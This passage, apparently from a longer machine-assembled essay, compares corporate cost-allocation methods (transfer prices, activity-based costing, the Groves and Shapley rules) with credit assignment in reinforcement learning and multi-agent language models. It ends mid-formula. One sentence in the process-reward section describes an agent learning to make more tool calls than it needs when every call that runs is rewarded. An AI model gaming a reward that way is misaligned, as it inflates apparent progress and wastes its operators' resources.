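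The most important of these methods comes from Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*. A linear program is a planning problem in which profits, costs and the use of resources are all proportional to quantities. Applied to a company, the method works as follows:

1. Headquarters announces a trial price for each resource that the divisions share, such as machine time.
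2. Each division finds the plan that gives it the most profit after paying those prices. It reports the plan's contribution to company profit and its use of the shared resources.
3. Headquarters calculates the best weighted mix of all the plans it has received so far, within the limits on shared resources.
4. The same calculation shows how much one more unit of each resource would be worth. These values become the new prices, and the process repeats until no division can offer a plan that improves the mix.

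Dirickx and Jennergren work through an example from Dantzig in which a single organizational unit must make a set of shipments as cheaply as possible while using at most 9 units of a shared resource.

| Plan | Cost of shipments | Shared resource used | Cost including the resource at a price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 18 | 107 |
| B | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| C | 57 | 10 | 87 |

Headquarters starts with plans A and B. An equal mix of the two uses 9 units of the resource and costs 70. Each unit of the resource saves (87 − 53)/18 ≈ 1.89, so headquarters announces that price, and the unit responds with plan C. The best mix is now one-tenth B and nine-tenths C, which also uses 9 units but costs 60. The price rises to (87 − 57)/10 = 3. No other plan improves on the mix at this price, so 60 is the lowest possible cost.

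However, the final price gives the unit no reason to adopt the mix. At a price of 3, plans B and C both cost it 87, and so does any mix of them. If it picks B, the shipments cost 27 more than necessary, and if it picks C, it exceeds the limit. Headquarters therefore has to send the weights as well as the price.

Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, concluded that in many cases no prices will lead divisions to make independent decisions that are best for the company. *A Note on the Possibility of Decentralization in a Model of Allocation* disputes their further claim that the best plan for the whole is generally not a best plan for the parts. Dantzig's example suggests how both can have a point. At a price of 3, the right mix is one of the unit's cheapest plans, but the price gives the unit no reason to prefer it to the others.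 *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* agrees that prices alone are generally not enough in linear problems. It proposes sending divisions a hierarchical ordering along with the prices, which often makes the weights unnecessary.

The difficulty arises because the problem is linear. In the component example, each extra sale lowers the selling price, so the sales division's profit has a single peak, and a price of 40 leads it to choose exactly 70 units. In a linear problem, the profit on each unit stays the same, so a division does best with as much of an activity as possible or as little as possible, or it earns the same profit at any amount.

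Dirickx and Jennergren describe a simulation in which Ljung and Selmer tested the method on planning data from a Swedish paperboard factory. Four sales areas competed for limited machine time. The best available plan earned 78% of the maximum profit after one round of prices and proposals, 87% after two, 97% after three and 98% after four. It reached the maximum after nine. These are good results for a process that a real company would probably repeat only three or four times. But if the company just announces the final prices and lets the sales areas act on them, their plans often break the shared limits. The simulation also had no real managers, who might gain by misreporting. As of 1979, Dirickx and Jennergren knew of no company that had tried to put such a method into practice.

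### Bargaining and the hold-up problem

Headquarters can also let the two managers bargain. If the factory and the sales division both know all the costs and the demand, they should agree to trade 70 components, because that quantity gives them the most profit to share. With equal bargaining power, each gets 2,450 of that profit. Bargaining produces the right quantity and also gives the factory some credit, while no single price in the earlier table does both.

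The weakness of bargaining is the hold-up problem, which appears earlier, when a division decides whether to invest. Suppose the factory can buy equipment that cuts its marginal cost from 40 to 30. The company's best quantity rises to 75 and its profit to 5,625, a gain of 725. If the equipment costs 500, the company should buy it. But the factory would pay the full 500 and get only half the gain, 362.50, in the next round of bargaining, so it refuses.

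*Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay, 1999) analyses how different pricing rules affect such investments. The table applies this analysis to the component example and adds an investment by the sales division that cuts the division's own cost from 20 to 10. This investment is also worth 725 to the company if the divisions trade the best quantity.

| Pricing rule | Units traded before investing | Factory's gain from its investment | Sales division's gain from its investment |
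|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 70 | 0 | 725 |
| Bargaining, equal shares | 70 | 362.50 | 362.50 |
| Factory sets the price | 35 | 362.50 | 181.25 |
| Marginal cost plus a fixed fee set by the factory | 70 | 725 | 0 |

With marginal-cost pricing, the factory's profit is zero before and after the investment, so it never invests. When the factory sets the price, it keeps all of its cost savings but sells only half the efficient quantity, so its incentive to invest is the same as under an equal split. The sales division does worse, because the factory sees when the division's costs fall and raises the transfer price from 110 to 115. A fixed fee lets the factory take the entire profit from the trade, which reverses the result of marginal-cost pricing.

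No row gives both divisions the full 725. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that bargaining usually works better than a price based on the factory's own cost report, because it at least leads to the right quantity. The main exception in practice is when the buyer's investments are important and the factory can't exaggerate its costs by much, in which case a price close to true marginal cost is better.

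Dual pricing is meant to avoid the choice by using two prices. Suppose headquarters credits the factory with 80 per component but charges the sales division 40. The sales division orders 70, the best quantity for the company, and the factory shows a profit of 2,800. But the divisions' profits now add up to 7,700 when the company has earned 4,900, and headquarters has to absorb the difference. The factory's incentive to invest can also be too strong. If the factory cuts its cost to 30, and headquarters lowers the charge to 30 but leaves the credit at 80, the factory gains 950 from an investment worth 725 to the company.

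A contract signed before anyone invests is more promising. Baldenius cites Edlin and Reichelstein (1995), among others, for the result that a simple advance contract can solve the hold-up problem if the divisions renegotiate it once they know more. In the component example, suppose the divisions agree in advance on 70 components for a fixed total payment. If the factory then cuts its marginal cost by 10, it keeps the whole saving of 700 on those units. The divisions bargain only over the extra 25 from raising the quantity to 75. The factory gets half of that, so it gains 712.50 in total and buys the equipment. Baldenius adds that companies rarely write formal contracts between divisions. But patient managers who trade with each other repeatedly may have less need of one, because each can lose future cooperation by taking advantage of the other.

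In these models, each manager knows the other's costs and revenues. Baldenius finds it odd that a company's divisions would know this when its headquarters does not. When each side has private information, bargaining also misses some profitable trades, but it often still does better than a price based on the supplier's reported cost.

There is less evidence from managers themselves. Journal of Accountancy's *Figuring out transfer pricing* (2017) reports a survey of 210 division managers in China by Clara Chen and colleagues. The researchers predicted how much freedom each company should give its managers over transfer prices, based on factors such as how standardized the product was and how much weight the company put on firm-wide performance. Managers rated their companies' pricing as less effective where they had more or less freedom than predicted. Because these are the managers' own ratings,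 the survey is better evidence about friction than about lost profit. Chen also describes how bargaining can fail, with the buyer going to an outside supplier at the company's expense when the two sides can't agree.

### Auctions between learning programs

Computer scientists have used payments to train systems made of many small programs. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade algorithm. Programs bid for the right to act on the current situation. The highest bidder pays its bid to the program that acted just before it, acts, and then collects payment from the program that acts next. Rewards from outside go to the program that is acting when they arrive.

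Suppose one program searches for a document, another reads it and a third answers a question, and a right answer earns 10. The first time the system succeeds, only the answering program profits. It can then afford to bid up to 10 for the chance to answer after a useful reading, which gives the reading program a reason to bid for useful documents. Over many attempts, the value of the final answer passes back to the earlier programs. A misleading report should earn little, even in an attempt that happens to end well, but only if the next program can tell that it is misleading, because a payment can be no more accurate than the buyer's estimate of what it is buying.

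Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, added a kind of bankruptcy by removing programs that ran out of money and introducing new ones. Baum also observed that a program's ideal bid equals the total reward the system can expect if that program acts now and the system acts as well as possible afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the Q-value. If every program bids its Q-value, the highest bidder is always the program that should act.

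Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that the earlier schemes would serve the system's overall goal, so they designed an auction for which they could give one. The winner at each step gets

payoff = reward + *γ* × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step)

where *γ* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The winner pays the second-highest bid instead of its own, an arrangement known as a Vickrey auction. A program's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't gain by bidding more or less than the situation is worth to it.

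When such auctions are linked in a chain, the seller receives the next winner's full bid, but that winner pays only the second-highest bid. A program with no close rival can therefore bid absurdly high without paying more, which makes the steps leading up to its turn look far too valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Poor outcomes can also be stable. If the right to act is worth 1 to one program and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0, the first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to displace it.

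Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every program an identical copy. A program and its copy value each situation the same, so when both bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives what the buyer pays. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, where no program can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs, and that the system acts optimally in this equilibrium. They don't prove that training will reach it.

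They tested the design on a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end within 20 steps. Systems without copies failed to find the best policy. Copies alone were not enough, because the programs drew their bids partly at random and a program and its copy could bid differently. In one version, bubbles led "go left" to outbid "go right". In the system that learned fastest, the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received that full amount.

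In another test, the programs were ready-made skills for opening a door and walking to a green or a blue goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the auction system adapted faster than a single model that chose among the same skills. *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) compares training a single model to a command economy, because one central objective adjusts every part at once. In the auction system, each program adjusts only to its own trades. The single model changed more of its internal weights when the reward moved, which fits this explanation for its slower adaptation but doesn't establish it. All of these tasks are tiny compared with a run of Kimi K2.5.

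### Paying a subtask for the state it leaves behind

Payments can also go down a hierarchy. The previous view's robot took the nearer door because the subtask of leaving the room ignored the rest of the journey. In Economic Hierarchical Q-learning, Schultink and colleagues correct this with two payments. The subtask's program, the child, first pays its parent a bid equal to the total reward it expects. When it finishes, the parent pays it a subsidy that depends on the state it leaves behind:

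subsidy for exit *e* = parent's value of *e* − parent's value of the worst exit

In the robot's maze, the upper exit is worth −2 to the parent and the lower exit is worth −6, so the subsidy is 4 for the upper exit and 0 for the lower.

| Door | Cost of leaving the room | Subsidy | Child's total before its bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Upper | −4 | 4 | 0 |

The child now takes the upper door, which is best for the whole journey. Its expected total is 0, so it bids 0. The parent receives 0, pays a subsidy of 4 and loses 2 on the remaining steps. Its total is −6, the true value of the best route.

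Once learning has settled, the child's bid cancels what it expects to earn, so its net reward is zero. The program at the top of the hierarchy collects the entire surplus. The factory was in the same position when it sold at marginal cost, because its price led to the right decision but its profit didn't reflect its contribution. The zero net reward doesn't affect training, because the child's bid is fixed before it acts and only the subsidy affects which door it takes. But a developer who used net rewards to decide which subtasks to keep would learn nothing from them.

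A parent can get the effect of the subsidy without a market. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) has the parent pass its values for the possible exit states directly to the child. The child needs to consider only those features of the outside world that affect the parent's values and that the child can change, such as the fuel left in a vehicle. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same principle, setting the reward for ending a subtask to the parent task's value for the resulting state. Schultink and colleagues argue that payments still have an advantage in widely distributed systems, because each program needs to deal only with its immediate parent and children.

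Schultink and colleagues' experiments give the method modest support. In a small refuelling task with 144 states, it found the better policy and MAXQ did not. In a larger taxi task with 5,500 states, it learned more slowly than MAXQ and did no better, probably because the locally best policy was already close to the best overall. They offer no proof that the subsidies settle at the right values. They also used only one program for each subtask and wrote it to bid honestly, so the experiments didn't test whether competition would produce honest bids.

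## The view that credit should be traced to each activity

Transfer prices work for what one division buys from another, but many costs have no single buyer. Machine set-ups, purchasing and inspection serve several products, and accountants call the shared cost of this work overhead. Any rule for spreading overhead changes the reported profit of every product and of the division that makes it. Supporters of the activity view want companies to trace each cost to the events that cause it. Some AI developers apply a similar idea to an agent's run, scoring its steps as well as its final answer.

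### How volume hides the cost of complexity

Traditional costing systems spread overhead in proportion to volume, for example by hours of direct labour or machine time. The accounting scholars Robin Cooper and Robert Kaplan argued in 1988 that this makes complex products with low sales look cheap, because such products need many set-ups, orders and inspections but few labour hours. Miller and Vollmann had made the underlying point in 1985. In the accounting professor Martin's summary, support costs depend on a factory's transactions rather than its output, and these transactions include ordering materials, matching supplies to demand and reworking faulty products.

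Activity-based costing follows these transactions in four steps:

1. The company groups its overhead into cost pools, one for each activity, such as setting up machines.
2. It chooses a cost driver for each pool, which is something countable that makes the pool's cost rise, such as the number of set-ups.
3. It divides each pool's cost by the total amount of the driver to get a rate.
4. It charges each product the rate times the amount of the driver that the product uses, and adds up the charges from all the pools.

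According to *Annotated Bibliography*, Cooper and Kaplan held that virtually all of a company's activities should count as product costs, especially for making decisions.

Suppose a factory has overhead of 100,000, all of it for setting up machines, and makes two products.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Labour hours | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Set-ups | 10 | 40 |
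| Overhead per unit, by labour hours | 10 | 10 |
| Overhead per unit, by set-ups | 2.22 | 80 |

Dividing the overhead by 10,000 labour hours gives 10 an hour, which is also 10 for each unit of either product. Dividing it by the 50 set-ups instead gives 2,000 per set-up. Product A's 10 set-ups then cost 20,000, or 2.22 a unit, and product B's 40 cost 80,000, or 80 a unit. The labour-hour rule therefore charges A for 70,000 of costs that B causes.

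The rule also affects what managers do. Suppose a separate division makes each product, and B's manager wants to make smaller batches to deliver faster. Smaller batches would bring in 20,000 more before overhead but would double B's set-ups to 80. If each set-up still costs 2,000, total overhead rises by 80,000 to 180,000. Under the labour-hour rule, B pays a tenth of the increase, or 8,000, and A pays the other 72,000. B's profit rises by 12,000 while the company's falls by 60,000. If headquarters charges for set-ups instead, B pays the full 80,000 and its manager drops the plan.

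### When activity costs are right for decisions

Now suppose B sells for 50 and costs 30 a unit in materials and labour, so it brings in 20,000 before overhead. If the company divides overhead by labour hours, B makes a profit of 10,000, and if it divides overhead by set-ups, B makes a loss of 60,000. That loss would be a good reason to stop making B if the company then saved the whole 80,000 of overhead charged to it. But if the people who set up the machines are on salary and keep their jobs, the company saves none of that overhead and loses the 20,000.

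Eric Noreen worked out in 1991 when activity-based costs give the right answer. Pereira (2004), in *Towards a Conceptual Foundation of Activity-Based Costing*, restates his three conditions, which are necessary as well as sufficient:

- Total cost divides into independent pools, each of which depends on only one activity.
- The cost of each pool is strictly proportional to the amount of its activity.
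- The total amount of each activity is the sum of the amounts that the individual products use.

These conditions make the arithmetic simple. If activity *k* costs *c*ₖ each time and product *j* uses it *d*ⱼₖ times, then

total overhead = Σₖ *c*ₖ × (Σⱼ *d*ⱼₖ)

Dropping product *j* removes its *d*ⱼₖ from every pool and saves Σₖ *c*ₖ*d*ⱼₖ, which is exactly what the system charges it.

Each condition can fail in a real factory. Inspection time may rise with both the number of batches and their size, so its cost depends on two drivers. Salaries don't fall in proportion to the number of set-ups. And if A and B can use the same machine settings one after the other, one set-up serves both, so the set-ups each product would need on its own add up to more than the actual total.

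Later researchers found that the requirements on the production process are even stricter. Pereira describes work by Bromwich and Hong, who require that making products together neither saves nor adds costs. Pereira adds that every unit of a driver must cost the same whichever product uses it, so a set-up for product B can't take longer than one for product A. The less proportional a cost is to output, the larger the error from applying an average rate. *Activity-based costing systems and incremental costs* also finds the conditions extensive, and warns that a system that doesn't meet them may mislead managers about prices, outsourcing and which products to keep.

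Pereira finds that activity-based costs are suitable for short-run decisions only when the activity has spare capacity. In the example, if the set-up crew is fully booked, another set-up for B displaces one for A and costs the company the profit on the displaced work, which can be far more than 2,000.

According to Management And Accounting Web, Noreen had doubted from the start that "fully traced" costs could show managers which costs they could avoid, and he didn't think a system for allocating all overhead would be worth its cost. This is a serious objection to using activity-based costs as a rule for dropping products, but a weaker objection to using them to decide what to investigate. An overhead cost of 80 per unit on a product that sells for 50 is a good reason to investigate B's set-ups, even if dropping B would turn out to save much less than 80,000.

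### Evidence from factories

Adoption of activity-based costing lagged behind its fame. Byrne, Stower and Torry (2009) cite surveys in which the share of large UK companies using it fell from 21% in 1994 to 17.5% in 1999. A 2001 survey in New Zealand put usage at 20.3%.

Ittner, Lanen and Larcker (2002), in *The Association Between Activity-Based Costing and Manufacturing Performance*, compared factories that used activity-based costing extensively with other factories. According to Aihara and Kondo (2005), in *A Review of Empirical Studies on Non-Financial Measurements*, the study used a survey of 2,789 US plants and controlled for each plant's industry, age, size, product mix and type of production. Extensive users had higher quality and reported greater improvements in quality and production time. Extensive use was not directly associated with significantly larger cost reductions, but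 a path analysis, which estimates a chain of relationships, linked it to lower costs through better quality and shorter production times.

Ittner and colleagues found no significant relationship, on average, between activity-based costing and return on assets. They found weak evidence that profitability depended on whether the method suited the plant's operations. It is plausible that results would vary, because a company with a few simple products has little to gain from a better way of dividing overhead among them.

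Banker, Bardhan and Chen (2008), in *The role of manufacturing practices in mediating the impact of activity-based costing*, give a different account of how any benefit from activity-based costing arises. They used a 1999 survey sent to about 27,000 US plants. Of the 1,250 plants with complete answers, 248 used activity-based costing extensively. These plants appeared to have improved their unit costs and delivery times slightly more than the others over the previous five years, but not their quality. Banker and colleagues then counted how many of six modern manufacturing practices each plant had adopted extensively, including just-in-time production, total quality management and self-directed teams. Once they included this count in the analysis, activity-based costing had no significant relationship with improvements in cost, delivery time or quality.

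Their explanation is that activity-based costing helps plants adopt the other practices, which in turn improve performance. If so, the benefit is real but small. They estimate the effect on unit costs at 0.08 of a step on a seven-step scale. Most steps cover about ten percentage points, so the effect is less than one percentage point over five years.

Another possibility is that well-run plants adopt everything fashionable, including new costing systems that themselves do nothing. Ittner and colleagues treated modern practices as a reason for adopting activity-based costing, not as a result of it. Banker and colleagues tested that order and found it fitted their data worse. But they surveyed each plant only once and didn't know when it had adopted the method, so they can't establish whether the practices or the costing came first. Neither study shows what happened when a plant changed only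 its costing. Together they give little reason to expect better tracing alone to raise profits.

### Estimating time instead of interviewing staff

Activity-based costing is also expensive to maintain. Companies typically interview or survey employees about how much time they spend on each activity, and must ask again whenever the work changes. Kaplan and Anderson (2004), in *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, acknowledge that these estimates are subjective and costly to check. They propose a version that requires estimating only the cost of supplying each unit of capacity, such as an hour of a crew's time, and the time each activity takes.

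Suppose the set-up crew in the earlier example costs 100,000 and can supply 2,500 hours of work, so each hour costs 40. A basic set-up takes 20 hours, and special tooling adds another 25. Kaplan and Anderson call a formula of this kind a time equation:

hours for a set-up = 20 + 25 (if it needs special tooling)

Product A never needs special tooling and product B always does. A's 10 set-ups then take 200 hours and B's 40 take 1,800.

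| | Hours used | Cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 200 | 8,000 | 0.89 |
| Product B | 1,800 | 72,000 | 72 |
| Unused capacity | 500 | 20,000 | – |

Counting set-ups treated every set-up as equal and charged the products for the crew's idle time. The new version corrects both errors. It also lists the 20,000 of unused capacity separately, so a manager can decide whether to find the crew more work or reduce its size. If a new product needs a different kind of set-up, the company can add a term to the equation without repeating the interviews.

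Kaplan and Anderson add that existing order and customer records can supply the data for millions of transactions, and that managers can check the time estimates by watching the work. They also report rapid profit improvements at several companies, but they chose these examples and didn't compare them with similar companies that kept their old systems. Time-driven costing still assumes that costs are proportional to time, so it can't show whether the company would save 72,000 by dropping B.

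### Charging overhead to change behaviour

Some companies have used overhead charges to steer managers, with little concern for their accuracy. The best-known example comes from a 1988 article by Toshiro Hiromoto on Japanese management accounting. As Webb summarizes it, Hitachi charged overhead in proportion to direct labour hours, the rule that American critics blamed for bad decisions. Hitachi wanted its factories to automate, and the rule made labour look more expensive than it was.

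For example, suppose a worker costs 20 an hour and the division is charged another 10 in overhead for each labour hour. A machine costs 25 for each hour of labour it replaces. The division buys the machine because it saves 30 and pays 25. The company saves only the wage, because the overhead doesn't disappear, so it loses 5 an hour for now. Headquarters can still be right to want the machine if automation brings later benefits that this year's accounts leave out, such as experience with the technology. The overhead charge may therefore guide the division better than an accurate one would, even though it is wrong by the standard of activity-based costing.

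Management And Accounting Web describes a factory that charged each product overhead based on how many parts and how many non-standard parts it had, to encourage simpler designs. Product costs improved significantly over time. But in the late 1980s, sales of mid-sized air conditioners grew quickly. A 2-horsepower model had as many standard parts as a 5-horsepower one but a very different price, so the rule made one of the factory's main products look less profitable. Management replaced the rule, which had been useful for guiding designers but was a poor measure of which products earned money.

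Zimmerman asked in 1979 why companies allocate fixed costs even though textbooks had long objected, and suggested two reasons. One is that an allocation can act as an internal tax. Suppose a manager has a budget of 100, needs 80 to run the division and might spend the rest on a nicer office. Headquarters can't see how much is waste. If it charges the division 15 for head-office costs, the manager has only 5 left to waste. The manager can't change this lump-sum charge, so it doesn't distort other decisions, and it limits waste even if the division caused none of the costs.

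Zimmerman's second reason is that an allocation can stand in for costs that are hard to observe. Suppose a shared computer costs 3,000 a month to lease and almost nothing to run. If it is free to use, divisions will submit jobs of little value and slow down everyone else's, much like the drivers who crowded onto the link road. Suppose also that each job causes delays that cost other divisions about 3, which nobody records. If there are 1,000 jobs a month, dividing the lease equally among them gives a charge of 3 per job, which makes each division take the delays into account. The charge matches the cost of the delays only because of the numbers chosen here. *Cost Allocation Revisited* later supported Zimmerman with a formal model of a shared facility that becomes congested. In the model, a manager has to choose the facility's capacity before knowing demand, and cost allocation works with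 the help of an anonymous reporting scheme.

Merchant and Shields (1993) likewise defended less accurate cost figures that lead to better decisions. This approach is risky because headquarters must know which behaviour it wants and how strongly managers will react. Magee (1988), in *Variable Cost Allocation in a Principal/Agent Model*, shows that this can be difficult. When a manager has private information about how useful a shared resource is, the best pay scheme depends on how much of it the manager uses. But the usual rule of charging more for more use may be a poor incentive, and in some circumstances the company should *pay* managers more for using more. For instance, an hourly charge for a new computer system discourages managers from experimenting with it, even when headquarters wants them to.

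### Scoring the steps of an AI agent

Process rewards apply the activity view to AI training by scoring individual steps. What counts as a step depends on the task. A model solving a mathematics problem writes a single long text, so a step is a stretch of reasoning. Zhang notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem in a hard competition. An agent works over multiple turns, so the trainer must identify which turn mattered and which tokens within it mattered.

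There are several ways to score a step:

- A process reward model, which is a model trained to grade intermediate steps, estimates whether a line of reasoning is correct.
- A general language model acts as a judge and grades a whole turn, such as whether a search was relevant.
- A program checks a tool call, for example whether it ran without an error or whether the code it wrote passed a test.
- The trainer resumes the attempt several times from just before and just after the step, and compares how often it succeeds.

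Zhang attributes a method of the last kind, which estimates the value of individual tokens, to Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025). It needs no separate judge, but it takes many extra runs. It is also harder to use with agents than with plain reasoning. For example, if an earlier tool call changed a database, giving the model the text of its attempt again does not restore the database to the same state.

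The scores must then enter the advantage. In one simple design, the trainer gives each turn the usual advantage for the final outcome and adds a second term for the turn's own score:

turn's advantage = outcome advantage + *w* × (turn's score − mean score) / standard deviation of scores

Here *w* sets how much the step scores count. Suppose an agent searches well, makes a faulty calculation and then writes a clear report of the wrong answer. The outcome advantage is −1. A judge scores the three turns 1, 0 and 1. Across the group of attempts, the mean and standard deviation of turn scores are both 0.5.

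| Turn | Outcome reward only | With *w* = 0.5 | With *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Faulty calculation | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Clear report | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

With *w* = 1, training discourages only the faulty calculation. Other designs also credit a step for the scores of later steps, so that a search is rewarded for the good work it makes possible.

A tool-call reward enters the calculation in the same way, but a program can usually check only part of what matters. A search may run without error and return a useless page. If the trainer rewards every call that runs, the agent may learn to make more calls than it needs. Counting set-ups can mislead in a similar way when some cost far more than others.

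Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for dividing credit in language models but does not rank them by their reported gains, because the results vary too much to compare directly. A fair test of step scores would have to give the outcome-only method the same amount of computation, since the extra runs and judges used for step scores take a lot of it. Process rewards, which score individual steps, are still rare for teams of agents. Zhang's survey of agent teams sorts 51 works by type of reward and classes only two as using process rewards, although another 15 combine different types.

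### Costs add up, but contributions may not

Like a machine set-up, a step in an agent's run is an event that someone can observe and count. A factory manager must ask the crew how they spend their time, but an agent system can record every tool call and token. An AI developer can therefore charge subagents almost exactly for the computation they use, as in time-driven costing.

A step's contribution is much harder to establish than a set-up's cost. The cost comes from wages and prices that the company has paid, but a step's score is usually a judgment by a person or a model. Zhang describes process reward models and judges as proxies for a step's effect, unless developers check their scores by continuing the attempt or changing the step and seeing what happens. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined closely, 32 were designed to handle intermediate steps that are hard to verify. Steps also differ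 in kind, and 20 of the 42 methods address the fact that a token, a tool call and a message are not interchangeable units. Pereira identifies the same difficulty when one set-up costs more than another.

Better judges wouldn't remove the main difference. Under Noreen's conditions, dropping one of B's set-ups saves 2,000 and dropping two saves 4,000, in any order. The contributions of an agent's steps often don't add up this way. Suppose an agent must find the founding years of two companies to say which is older. Each search succeeds half the time, independently of the other, and the agent can answer only if both succeed. Its chance of answering is 25% at the start, 50% after the first successful search and 100% after the second.

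A trainer might credit each search with how much it raises the chance of success. The first search gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.5. These credits add up to the total increase of 0.75, and every estimate behind them is correct. But if the agent runs the same searches in the opposite order, their credits swap, even though each search does the same work in either order and the answer needs both searches.

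## The view that each unit should earn its marginal contribution

The two searches earn different credit because the trainer compares each one only with what came before it. Supporters of the marginal-contribution view credit each unit with what the joint result would lose without it. For a division, this figure includes its effects on other divisions, which divisional profit leaves out. Headquarters also needs this figure to decide whether to keep the division.

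### What the company would lose

If an outside supplier offers the same component at 60, the best plan for the factory and sales division doesn't change, because the factory still makes it for 40. Together they still earn 4,900. Without the factory, the sales division could buy outside and earn *q*(120 − *q*), which is at most 3,600. Without the sales division, the factory would earn nothing, because nobody outside buys the component. The factory's marginal contribution is therefore 4,900 − 3,600 = 1,300, and the sales division's is the full 4,900.

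Headquarters can work this out only if the divisions report the factory's cost and the demand for the product honestly. The economist Theodore Groves found a way to make honest reports pay in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), and Groves and Loeb applied it to companies in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (1979). Each division reports its costs or revenues, and headquarters picks the plan with the highest total reported profit. Each division then receives a score:

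score of division *i* = its own actual profit + the profits the other divisions report for the plan − *h*ᵢ

Here *h*ᵢ can be any amount that doesn't depend on division *i*'s report. Suppose headquarters sets it at the most the other divisions could earn without *i*, according to their own reports. If all divisions report honestly, each division's score equals its marginal contribution.

The table shows how the factory fares with different reports when the sales division is honest. The scheme ignores internal payments, so the factory's own profit is minus its costs. The last column shows what would happen if headquarters instead paid the factory its reported cost for each component.

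| Factory's reported cost | Components ordered | Groves score | Profit at a transfer price equal to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 1,275 | −750 |
| 40 (true) | 70 | 1,300 | 0 |
| 50 | 65 | 1,275 | 650 |

A division does best by reporting truthfully because headquarters maximizes the division's reported profit plus everyone else's. When the division's report is true, that sum is also the division's own score, apart from the fixed *h*ᵢ. A false report makes headquarters maximize something other than that score. Truthful reporting is best even if other divisions lie. By contrast, if every division received the company's actual profit, the factory might want to overstate its cost to offset an inflated sales forecast. The second-price auction that Chang and colleagues adapted for learning programs is a special case of the Groves scheme.

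One of the scheme's main problems is that the scores add up to 6,200 when the company has earned 4,900, so a company that paid them out in money would need another 1,300. Headquarters can deduct fixed sums, but economists have since proved that, in general, no choice of *h*ᵢ makes the scores add up to the company's profit in every case.

The other drawback is that divisions can collude. Suppose the factory understates its cost by 10 and the sales division overstates the price customers will pay by 20. Headquarters then orders 85 components. The factory's score rises to 1,475 and the sales division's to 5,525, while the company's profit falls to 4,675. Neither division could gain by lying alone, but each one's lie raises the other's score.

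### Shares that add up

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule whose shares always add up to the total. Imagine that the units join the company one at a time, and that each earns what it adds on joining. A unit's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ over groups *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of units, |*S*| is the number in group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is what the group can earn by itself. For the two searches, averaging over both orders gives each a credit of 0.375. In the company, the factory adds nothing if it joins first and 1,300 if it joins second, while the sales division adds 3,600 if it joins first and 4,900 if it joins second.

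| | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1,300 | 650 |
| Sales division | 4,900 | 4,250 |
| Total | 6,200 | 4,900 |

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for teams of language models and gives three reasons to call these values fair. Units that contribute equally get equal credit, units with no effect get none, and the credits sum to the total.

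But the Shapley value gives units less incentive to do well. The equipment that cuts the factory's cost to 30 raises the factory's marginal contribution by 725, the company's full gain, but raises its Shapley value by only 362.50. The factory would therefore refuse to pay 500 for the equipment, just as it did when the two divisions bargained.

The Shapley value can also reward a unit for doing nothing useful. Suppose the sales division finds another outside supplier who charges 50. The company still buys from its own factory, so its profit stays at 4,900. The division's marginal contribution also stays at 4,900, but its Shapley value rises by 312.50 because it could now earn 4,225 alone. This is credit misassignment, and it would give the division a reason to spend money on a search that doesn't help the company.

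No other formula can remove the conflict entirely. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that one fixed number per unit can account for the value of every group only if the units never interact. In the company, each number would have to equal what the division can earn alone, which is 0 for the factory and 3,600 for the sales division. These add up to 3,600, so 1,300 of the joint profit belongs to neither division by itself.

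### Telephone bills at Cornell

Cornell University used a version of the Shapley value to charge its departments for long-distance calls. Billera, Heath and Raanan describe the method in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978). The university bought service in bulk, so the cost of one call depended on all the others. Billera and colleagues treated each small amount of calling as a separate unit and imagined calls of every type growing from zero to their actual volume in fixed proportions. The price of a type of call is its marginal cost, averaged over this growth:

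*p*ᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂*C*(*t***x**)/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

Here **x** lists the actual volume of each type of call, *C* is the total cost, and *t* is the fraction of the actual volume reached so far.

For example, suppose the bill for *a* minutes of daytime calls and *b* minutes of evening calls is 10√(4*a* + *b*). With 100 daytime minutes and 225 evening minutes, the bill is 250. One more daytime minute adds 0.80 to the bill and one more evening minute adds 0.20, but charging these prices for every minute would bring in only 125. The averaging rule gives prices of 1.60 and 0.40, which bring in exactly 250. But a department now pays 1.60 for an extra daytime minute that costs the university 0.80, so it may make too few calls. This matters less if the goal is to divide the bill fairly than if it is to guide how much people call.

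### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer developed a similar idea for learning programs in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). Their difference reward is

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*ᵢ, the other units' actions) − *G*(*c*ᵢ, the other units' actions)

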